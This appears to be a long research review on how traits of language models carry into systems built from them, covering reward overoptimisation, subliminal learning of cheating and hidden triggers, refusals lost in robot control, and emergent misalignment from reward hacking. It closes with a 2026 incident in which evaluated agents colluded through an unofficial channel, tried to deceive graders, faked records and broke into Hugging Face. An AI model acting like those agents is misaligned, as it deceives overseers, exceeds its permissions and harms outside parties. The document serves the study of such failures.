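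Later work found the same rise and fall in other methods. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it when training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model gives worse results when n is large. They also designed a more cautious selection method whose results don't get worse as the number of samples grows. This method still depends on the original model giving good answers a reasonable probability.

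How well a KL penalty works depends on how large the reward model's rare mistakes can be. Suppose one output in a million wrongly earns a reward of a billion. If training makes that output ten times as common, the average reward rises by 9,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.00001 nats. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, a system can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's quality, a KL penalty allows real improvement. Two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they doubt that the errors are unrelated to quality. Capping the reward would prevent the extreme case.

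Training reward models on more data helps, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true scores and up to 8,192 samples per question. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the smaller reward models, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best true score that selection could reach grew roughly with √log M. In the simplest form of this law, that 500-fold increase in data raises the gain by only about 40%. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong, though the fit was slightly worse. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, so the exact law is less certain than the diminishing returns.

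Their theory also implies that the distance developers let a system move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of comparison data. A successor that optimises far harder than today's systems against a learned judge would soon need an impractical number of comparisons to follow that rule. Collecting new ratings during training may be a better use of effort, because people can then judge the unusual answers the system has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should raise the final true score, but they had not tested the assumptions behind the calculation.

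### Proposing, predicting and scoring

A language model could do any of a planner's three jobs: proposing plans, predicting their results and scoring them. For example, one possible plan for a household robot cleaning a bathroom is to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases poisonous chlorine gas.

If a language model only proposes plans, a dangerous proposal does no harm as long as the rest of the planner is sound. The predictor forecasts gas, the scorer gives that result a very low score, and the robot does something else. Searching more plans will turn up more dangerous suggestions but also more good ones, and the planner can tell them apart. A poor proposer does lasting damage only by leaving out good plans, which the planner then can't choose.

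If the proposer is sound but the predictor fails to account for the gas and predicts a spotless bathroom, the search will favour the plan because of that mistake. Search generally tends to favour plans whose value is overestimated. If 16 plans are equally good and the predictions of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will be overestimated by about 1.8 on average. With 1,000 plans, the figure is about 3.2. Considering more plans therefore makes the top-ranked plan less trustworthy, unless the plans also differ enough in real value. The robot can detect a prediction error by comparing the predicted outcome with the actual one, although in this case it would do so too late.

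An error in scoring is harder to discover. Suppose the predictor correctly predicts gas, but the scorer measures only how clean the tiles are. The robot mixes the chemicals, the gas appears as predicted, and the plan still gets full marks. The robot has no evidence that anything went wrong, so someone else has to judge the result, as in the audits that Moya and colleagues propose. If the scorer also supplies training rewards, its errors will shape future proposals.

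| Language model's role | Example of an error | Effect of searching more plans | What can reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Suggests mixing the chemicals | More good and bad plans to sort | A sound predictor and scorer |
| Predictor | Expects no gas | Favours plans with overestimated results | Comparing the prediction with the outcome |
| Scorer | Ignores the gas | Favours results with undeserved scores | An independent judgment of the outcome |

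So far, this ranking rests on reasoning about idealised planners. An experiment could test it by putting the same flawed language model in each role in turn while keeping the other two parts accurate. A proposer could do more harm than the table indicates if it learned which dangerous plans its predictor misjudges.

Using one language model for all three jobs would remove much of the protection. If a predictor and a separate safety check each miss 1 dangerous plan in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 1 in 10,000 will get past both. If both come from a model that has never learned about chlorine gas, they may miss the same plans, and as many as 1 in 100 could get through. SIMA 2 comes close to this arrangement, using Gemini as both agent and judge.

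This qualifies the argument that language models will bring their problems into every successor. Developers can tolerate many of a language model's faults if it only proposes plans and they can check those plans by independent, reliable means. They can do this for mathematical proofs. To check a plan for cleaning a bathroom, they would need a good model of the physical world and a score that covers everything people care about, and they may be tempted to use a language model for both.

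### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system can behave badly although each of its parts seems safe. Suppose trustworthy people never take a certain harmful action. A language model trained to imitate them can't rule the action out, so it gives the action a probability of 0.001. The imitation is still excellent, with a KL divergence from the people to the model of only 0.001 nats. Developers then train an agent by reinforcement learning and keep it close to the model.

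An agent that takes the harmful action once in a thousand times has zero KL divergence from the model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never would. The people are close to the model and the model is close to the agent, but the agent need not be close to the people, because KL divergence doesn't behave like distance on a map. If the agent were allowed a divergence of 6.9 nats from the model, it could take the harmful action every time.

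Cohen and colleagues argue that new situations make this worse. An ideally open-minded imitator that has never seen people in some situation can't rule out that they would behave in a simple way there, including one that earns nearly the maximum reward. They prove that an agent can switch to such behaviour while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator small, however safe the people were. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The proof concerns an idealised predictor that no computer could run, so it points to a possible weakness in real language models but doesn't establish how serious it is.

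The researchers looked for the weakness in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. A small program rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers allowed the agent a total divergence from Mixtral of either 10 or 20 nats over the conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the program gave its empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which was evidently higher than the agent's expected score from talking. The agent used most of the 20 nats at the start, because once the conversation was silent, Mixtral itself gave more silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time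 and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

None of the parts was dangerous by itself. Mixtral rarely fell silent, the scoring program judged ordinary sentences reasonably well, and the limit on divergence was tighter than it looks. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of 1 in 22,026 certain, but the researchers doubt that even that small a fraction of real conversations contain a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student. The fault appeared when optimisation connected an unlikely behaviour of the model to an unusual case in the scoring. Developers who tested the model and the scoring program separately on ordinary conversations could easily have missed it.

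Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It would keep several plausible theories of how the trusted people behave, and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If any theory gave an action zero probability, the agent couldn't take it, and the agent would ask for help when too few actions remained. With high probability, an agent that behaved similarly to this imitator would also behave similarly to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version from a large language model, and customers might prefer an agent that carries on to one that keeps asking for help.

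## Experiments on what passes from a language model into the system built on it

Cohen and colleagues built a badly behaved agent from parts that seemed harmless. Other experimenters start with a language model that has a known trait, use it to build or train another system, and check whether the new system has the trait too. Further training can change a system's behaviour by itself, so the usual control is the same system built with a language model that lacks the trait.

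### Teachers and subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual design:

1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
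2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student many questions such as what its favourite animal is.

After training only on numbers, the student often mentions cats more than it did before. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, and that a similar trait sometimes strengthens more than the teacher's own trait.

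Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. They explained this by looking at what a single step of training does to the weights. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ, and a little training on cats has moved the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be a table showing how much each output on the number lists changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on those lists have then changed by about JΔ. If training penalises the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by

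δ = η JᵀJΔ.

Multiplying this change by the teacher's shows whether the two models moved in a similar direction:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If the cat training changed the teacher's numbers at all, the student moves partly in that direction.

A network with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its output on numbers is a + b, and its liking for cats is a. Training the teacher to like cats raises a by 0.1, which also raises its output on numbers by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights can match that output by raising a and b by 0.05 each, which is what gradual training does. Its liking for cats then rises by 0.05, although it was trained only on numbers. If a third weight controlled the liking for cats instead, the student would match the numbers and like cats no more than before.

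The argument covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, whereas many experimenters give the teacher an instruction instead. It does not predict how large the effect will be.

### How much the base model matters

Several later experiments found that traits rarely pass between model families in this way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports six tests between OLMo, an open model, and Qwen, using preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. In four of them, the student mentioned the teacher's preferred animal less often than before training, and in the other two it did so more often, by 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points.

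*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that a teacher producing these lists of numbers behaves much like a random network. Its preference for cats changes the numbers in an arbitrary way, and a student can pick up the preference from them only if it has the same arbitrary structure.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile even between copies of one model. They attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how complicated it can be. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. When they left out the standard instruction that comes before the questions and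 tells the model it is Qwen, the share at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute part of this. They trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and the preference still passed to the student. They also tested what the teacher and student have to share for the preference to pass, using versions of Pythia that differed in their random initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. For each student, they measured how much more probability it gave to the teacher's animal than a matching control did.

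| What the teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is not strictly necessary, because students beat every control more often than expected by chance in all of these conditions. But the median rise was about 44 times larger when the teacher and student were copies of the same model. The gap was narrower within the OLMo family, where the median rise was 9.6 points for copies and 2.5 for models that shared neither initial weights nor pretraining data. In some students, the preference rose far more than the median, in one case by 61.1 points even though the teacher and student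 differed in both initial weights and data order. The largest rises between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

The teacher can pass on its preference partly through how often it uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random according to the teacher's frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order, but they still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. When earlier researchers shuffled a teacher's numbers in larger models, they lost most of the effect, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models. A filter that searches for words about animals will miss it in either form.

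Developers often train a student model on the probability that its teacher gave to every possible next token, which provides much more information than the teacher's output tokens alone. When Tang and colleagues did this, preferences no longer passed consistently better between copies of the same model than between different models, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Pythia-160M passed it to a model 17 times its size, though it picked up little from larger teachers.

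But this signal was less hidden than the one in the numbers. The training text mentioned no animals, yet the teacher still gave animal names more probability than usual. When the researchers left those names out of the calculation, transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply, and transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared. A developer who inspected the teacher's probabilities as well as its text might well have noticed the preference.

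### Cheating and hidden triggers

A liking for animals is harmless and can be produced with a single instruction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more serious traits pass from teacher to student. One was a tendency to cheat in a chess environment where a player can win only by tampering with the game. To create the teacher, they altered the internal activity of a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to make it cheat, and it won 90.6% of its games. They then trained three students on 100,000 number sequences that the teacher had generated.

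The three students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model, and won 43.2%. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of randomly altered teachers, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not in itself make a model cheat. The rates are rough because each student played only 64 games, but those three all cheated in at least half of theirs.

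Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Its students were trained only on numbers, yet they answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none of the others. The hidden behaviour in this example is harmless, but it is worrying that the students inherited the trigger as well as the response, because a test without women's names would have shown nothing unusual.

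Both results relied on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the numbers a teacher had written, they needed 50 times as much data to pass on the French trigger, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. They say their work shows that such transfer is possible, not that it is common in commercial training.

The base model mattered here too. A Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it was trained on answers to unrelated questions from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. A student based on Nemotron, NVIDIA's language model, scored 9.8% before similar training and 9.5% after. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct practice raised its score to 80.9%.

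These results are fairly reassuring for a successor with a new architecture and its own random initial weights. Most of what a teacher passes on to it will probably be in the content of the teacher's output, where developers can look for it. That content could still transmit a great deal. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through ordinary prose, even after the researchers had filtered out direct references to those preferences.

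The results are less reassuring when developers make the successor by converting an existing model. Converting Llama into a partly Mamba-based model, for example, involved copying Llama's weights and training the new model on Llama's output. Those conditions are close to the ones in which hidden traits pass most easily, although none of these experiments tested a converted model.

### Refusals in conversation and in robot control

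A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may carry it out when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave five unsafe tasks to seven leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. One task is openly violent, though its target is a doll. The others sound routine but would create a hazard such as an explosion. The researchers kept each model's weights the same and changed only how the model was used. The table shows how often the models refused in conversation and in a simulator.

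| The model's part in the task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Gives a user instructions | 73% |
| Describes its plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes a program for the robot, without seeing the scene | 25% |
| Moves the robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Moves the grippers, with a list of the objects as well | 18% |
| Sets the angles of the robot's joints | 19% |

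The list of objects controls for the possibility that a model complies only because it fails to recognise something in the picture. For three of the tasks, models describing a plan refused in 172 of 210 attempts. When they controlled the grippers and had the same list, they never refused those tasks. The models had no further training that could have erased the refusals. Their earlier training had taught them to decline in words, and that habit mostly did not extend to moving an arm.

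Six of the models then controlled a real pair of robot arms. When moving the grippers, they refused in 18% of 612 trials, close to the simulated rate. Three of them were also tested setting the joint angles directly, and they refused in 41% of those 252 trials, somewhat more than in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nothing on the real robot, although it had refused every request in conversation.

Sun and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Some models mistook one object for another. Others named the object correctly but did not work out what would happen to it. In 174 trials, a model went ahead with a task that risked an explosion without mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mention these dangers in conversation. A few times a model recognised both the object and the action and went ahead anyway.

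Each task had only one wording, and another language model labelled the simulated trials, so the exact rates could change with a different set-up. Damaging a doll also isn't really violent, and two Claude models gave instructions for it every time a user asked in conversation. But refusals fell for all seven models, by much more than these weaknesses seem likely to explain.

Vision-language-action models have a similar problem. For *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need almost the same movements but differ in safety, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained four controllers, including π0, only on the safe versions. As the controllers got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones, which they had never practised, because they had learned the skill without learning when not to use it. The same pattern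 appeared on a real robot arm.

In many safety tests, a robot may appear to refuse a dangerous instruction when it is only too clumsy to carry it out. The tests here pair each dangerous instruction with a safe version, and if the robot can carry out the safe one, clumsiness is no longer a good explanation for its failure on the dangerous one.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, a separate vision-language model was meant to check the scene and stop unsafe actions, but the robot inherited that model's blind spots, so a working module still introduced faults. In the other, they added examples of refusal to the robot's training, but when the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike, the controllers relied on superficial cues to tell them apart.

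Developers can get better results with models that only view images and give answers. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes safety training for models that point to things in an image. After this training, the models refused 97.2% of harmful requests directed at people, but only 59.0% of those directed at robots and 64.0% of those directed at property. Such training can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. Two earlier methods raised one model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 21%, one to 64% and the other to 95%.

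The cleanest test of inheritance would measure one model's refusals before and after developers trained it to control a robot. Neither study included this test, because Sun and colleagues never changed the weights, and Chen and colleagues compared early and late stages of robot training. Both studies show that a developer can't assume a robot will behave well just because the language model it's built on does.

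### What robot training erases

Training a vision-language model to control a robot can damage abilities it already had. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen3-VL's score on a test of whether particular objects appear in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot movements. Random yes-or-no answers would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The score therefore doesn't measure how much it could still recognise. Training on equal parts robot data and ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the decline.

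Other controllers lose knowledge more selectively. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA, an open robot controller, with the vision-language model its developers started from. OpenVLA did much worse in nearly every subject, especially on traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather symbols, but it recognised colours as well as the original model. The likely reason is that robot training uses colours constantly, as in "pick up the red block", but hardly ever involves a warning sign. If so, a robot could lose knowledge that matters for safety because its training tasks never needed it.

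A language model can keep most of its general abilities when it is trained to act. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes a controller that expresses its movements in ordinary language, so that robot training looks more like what the backbone already does. Its developers trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, and it lost little on general questions about pictures. SIMA 2 also kept most of its backbone's ability after training on video games. The training method seems to strongly affect how much of the language model a successor keeps.

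Engineers at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, looked for a way to protect the backbone without making the robot slow. π0, one of their earlier controllers, used an action network to produce smooth movements quickly, about 10 times a second, but it often failed to follow instructions. When it was told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Another earlier version, which output its movements as tokens, followed instructions better but made only 1.3 decisions a second.

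*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes the trouble to the action network's random initial weights. When the robot's movement is wrong, ordinary training corrects every weight that contributed to the error, including the backbone's. While the action network is still poor, many of those corrections are likely to be unhelpful and to disturb weights that were already useful.

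Freezing the backbone would protect it completely, but it doesn't work. The pretrained model has never seen robot data, and with a frozen backbone the robot scored 0% on the harder tasks. So Driess and colleagues trained both networks, with separate goals:

L = −Σ log p(next token) + ‖u − f‖².

The first term trains the backbone to predict tokens, including ordinary text about images and rough codes for the robot's movements. The movement codes adapt the backbone to robot control. The second term trains the action network, whose output f should match the correction u that would turn a noisy sequence of movements into the right one. The action network still uses the backbone's keys and values, but training treats them as fixed, so errors in the second term never change the backbone. The researchers call this *knowledge insulation*.

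The new controller improved the robot's ability to follow instructions, and the π0 controller needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well. Practice on ordinary images and text also helped the robot handle objects it hadn't seen in training. The gain in overall skill was less certain, because the new controller scored 0.55 on a public set of robot tasks and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of error of 0.09. Driess and colleagues say the robot still ignores some instructions, probably because its training data lets it guess the task from the scene.

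Their experiments measured skill and attention to instructions, but not refusals. A method that preserves a backbone's knowledge of what a stove is might also preserve its tendency to refuse to put dangerous things on one, but the results from Sun and colleagues suggest that this tendency may do little good in a robot. The method might also preserve the backbone's faults. Forgetting removes both good and bad traits, so preventing it will make the new system inherit more of both.

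### When learned cheating spreads

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, gives evidence that a language model that learns one bad habit through reinforcement learning can develop others. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later experiment. Scores for wider misbehaviour rose at about the point in training when a model learned to hack its rewards, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to do so. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the misbehaviour.

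The formula for training with a KL penalty doesn't predict this spread, because it treats each question separately. The misbehaviour presumably spread through shared weights, as the accepted wrong answer did in Li and colleagues' small transformer.

*Inoculation prompting* is a simple remedy. Developers add an instruction during training that presents the cheating as acceptable, for example by saying that the purpose of the exercise is to pass the tests by any means. The model still learns to cheat, but in *Shallow Beliefs* its scores for wider misbehaviour were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic had also found that the method worked.

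If the same cheating leads to other bad behavior under one instruction but not another, the actions alone can't explain the difference. The model's associations with cheating must also matter, and a language model has learned from human writing that people who cheat often lie as well. The agents that drove boats in circles to collect points had no such associations, so their trick had no obvious way to lead to dishonesty. A successor that contains a pretrained language model may therefore fail in a way that a game-playing system without one would not.

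Those associations are harder to change in advance. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on invented documents which explained that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even when someone argued against it. But it still developed the wider misbehaviour when it learned to cheat, so a model can state a belief that has little effect on how training changes it.

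Inoculation prompting also doesn't stop the cheating. A successor that alters its tests but is otherwise honest is safer than one that deceives people generally, though its programs still don't work, so developers would have to fix the reward too.

### False beliefs about the state of the world

A language model that plans must predict what its actions will do. If it instructs a robot to open a door and wrongly predicts that the door will open, its next instruction may be to walk through it. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, by Xinyuan Song and Zekun Cai, measures how often such mistakes occur and whether a separate world model can reduce them.

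Song and Cai used planning tasks made up of many linked items, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. After choosing an action, the language model predicts the new status of the items. The *hallucinated-state rate* is the share of these predictions that turn out to be wrong. Their hybrid, HYBRID-WM, works as follows:

1. A small network, trained on records of what really happened, predicts the result of each available action.
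2. The language model receives a shortlist of these predictions, chooses an action and makes its own prediction.
3. The system compares the two predictions for the chosen action.
4. If they disagree too much, the language model has to reconsider. If the action looks risky, the system also considers safer ones.

The system compares the two predictions by dividing the number of items predicted to change in both by the number predicted to change in at least one. If the language model predicts that items A and B will change, and the small network predicts that B and C will, they agree on one item out of three, so the score is 0.33.

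In live runs with GPT-4o-mini, the world model reduced the hallucinated-state rate from 17.6% to 3.5% and increased the amount of text the language model processed by about 20%. The language model completed every task with or without the world model, but this may be because the averages cover only completed runs. In another set of live runs on one kind of task, success rose from 75.5% to 79.5% with the world model.

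The most impressive gains come from a simulator that imitates GPT-4o-mini's choices and mistakes. Success rose from 66.8% for the best basic language agent to 83.8% for the hybrid, and the expected number of steps with an error fell from 3.1 to 1.3 out of ten. The small network didn't have to be good at planning to help. Its simplest version completed 50.9% of tasks alone, but the hybrid that used it completed 76.8%.

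Song and Cai also tested planners that used a world model but no language model. The best of them had a lower hallucinated-state rate than the hybrid (6.0% against 7.9%) but completed only 62.5% of the tasks. Removing the language model therefore improved the predictions but made the planning worse in this set-up, which gives some support to the strong version of the hybrid claim. However, the language model in this comparison was simulated.

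The world model helped much less in a messier task that involved following links between facts. It reduced the hallucinated-state rate only from 88.8% to 79.7%, while the amount of text rose by about 75%. The main planning tasks were unusually favourable because the researchers could train the small network on perfect records and every item had one clearly defined status, whereas a setting such as a kitchen has no list of items and their statuses.

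These results partly support the idea, which Rao and colleagues proposed without testing, that a hybrid could be safer than the language model inside it. A separate world model corrects false predictions where it can be trained well. But it does not correct a faulty score, which was the problem with the household robot that correctly predicted the gas.

### What persisted, what faded and what was new

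| Route | Persisted | Faded | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Preferences, cheating and a hidden trigger, when teacher and student shared a base model | Most of the effect of number lists, when the base models differed | – |
| Starting weights | General knowledge, when developers protected the backbone | Knowledge that robot training didn't use | Skill at unsafe tasks that the robot had never practised |
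| Starting weights, followed by reinforcement learning | Associations between cheating and other misbehaviour, probably | Wider misbehaviour, under inoculation prompting | Misbehaviour that nobody had rewarded |
| Working module | False predictions about the world, in a language model working alone | Most of those predictions, on tidy tasks with a separate world model | The blind spots of a separate safety checker |
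| Working module in control of a robot | Ability to carry out the task | Refusals | – |

The language models' useful and harmful traits passed on separately. Refusals largely disappeared in robot control while the ability to act remained, and cheating passed to student models through data that looked harmless. This is worse than if the finished system inherited all of the traits or none, because a developer who tests the language model may find safeguards that the finished system lacks.

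None of these experiments tests a successor more capable than today's language models. The students were small models or copies of existing ones, and the robots did simple household jobs. Pythia-160M passed its preference to a model 17 times its size, but both were far weaker than current systems. A more capable successor might correct some inherited errors by checking them against experience, or it might pursue an inherited bad habit more effectively. Researchers could begin to test this in a narrow field such as formal mathematics. They could plant a harmless trigger in a language model, train a much stronger prover from it by search and reinforcement learning, and see whether the trigger still works.

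## What deployed agents have shown

The most capable agents in use today are already hybrids. Each combines a pretrained language model with heavy reinforcement learning and tools such as a web browser. Developers often run many copies or attempts at once, which adds a simple form of search. Most agents lack a separate world model, but they are the closest thing to a successor system now in use.

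### The case for building on language models

Some researchers think a successor would be safer if it contained a language model. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made this argument about *language agents* in their 2023 paper *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. These programs call a language model repeatedly to plan and choose actions, and they keep their goals as text that people can read. An agent organising a conference might write "book a hall for 200 people" in its plan, then call the model again to decide whom to email.

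Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design helps with three problems. The first is reward misspecification, or rewarding the wrong thing, as in the boat-racing game. A language agent's developers can state the goal in a sentence instead of designing a score. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. A robot whose charger was always by a window in training might learn to look for windows, but an agent with the written goal "find the charger" should still look for the charger in a new building. The third is that people can't interpret most neural networks, but they can read a language agent's plans.

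Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expect people to be able to predict a language agent much as they predict each other, from what it seems to want and believe. They point out that this doesn't require the agent to have real beliefs, only to behave as though it does. Words such as "believe" have only that sense here. The two suggested that the rise of language agents should cut estimates by a factor of about ten for the risk that humans catastrophically lose control of AI if AGI is built. Their claim doesn't cover people misusing AI.

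Seth Herd expects the first AI capable of taking control to be a language model with added faculties. He is most excited by the prospect of an AI that reasons in English, which he sees as a large advantage over the designs LeCun and Byrnes have in mind. He also wants a separate copy of the model to review an agent's plans before it acts, though he accepts that a very intelligent model could probably get around the review.

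### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

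OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. The agents found that they could leave messages for one another on a server that OpenAI provided for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting the program.

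They could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym, and believed the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any that had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face's data might reveal how the scorer worked, and on 11 July agents broke into the company's systems. About 700 took part before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems six days later.

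The attack therefore depended on a false belief about the scorer. A planner that modeled the scorer accurately would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face and could have submitted the calculated flags on the first night. OpenAI might then have recorded an excellent result. A better world model might have prevented the break-in but made the cheating harder to notice.

### Written goals and learned goals

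The agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other method. They discussed this restriction at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that they did what they were told.

The incident is also a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. OpenAI had stated the goal in ordinary language, and the agents had evidently understood it, but they pursued a passing score instead.

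OpenAI traced this partly to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing inputs against a hidden original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and also earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official channel, and it believes this led some of them to improvise unofficial ones.

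A language agent of the kind Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe stores its goal as text, but reinforcement learning puts part of what drives an agent into its weights. The written goal can stay unchanged while the agent's behaviour shifts towards whatever earned reward. Their argument therefore works best for lightly trained agents, which developers have moved away from because heavy training makes agents more capable.

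The claim about predictability did only slightly better. We can explain the agents' behaviour in everyday terms, since they wanted to pass, thought the scorer was watching and tried to deceive it, but their behaviour was much harder to predict. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had been very wrong about, including the number of agents and their goals. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

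### What the written reasoning revealed

The agents' readable reasoning was much more useful. A modern agent writes out its reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before it acts. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. Cotra had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, but their reasoning showed that most were trying to learn about the scorer. The investigators might not have learned this from a log of actions alone, because the actions might have looked much the same either way.

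OpenAI also found that the agents reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the automated graders. This fits earlier evidence from METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025), which describes catching reward hacking with simple chain-of-thought monitoring.

The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained a result an agent had faked, though all the fakes the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned not to worry about their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the investigators could read the agents' motives partly because of that training policy.

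Readable reasoning helps only if someone reads it in time. On 27 June an OpenAI security tool raised an alert that staff linked to agents using the software server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several failures to act on warnings.

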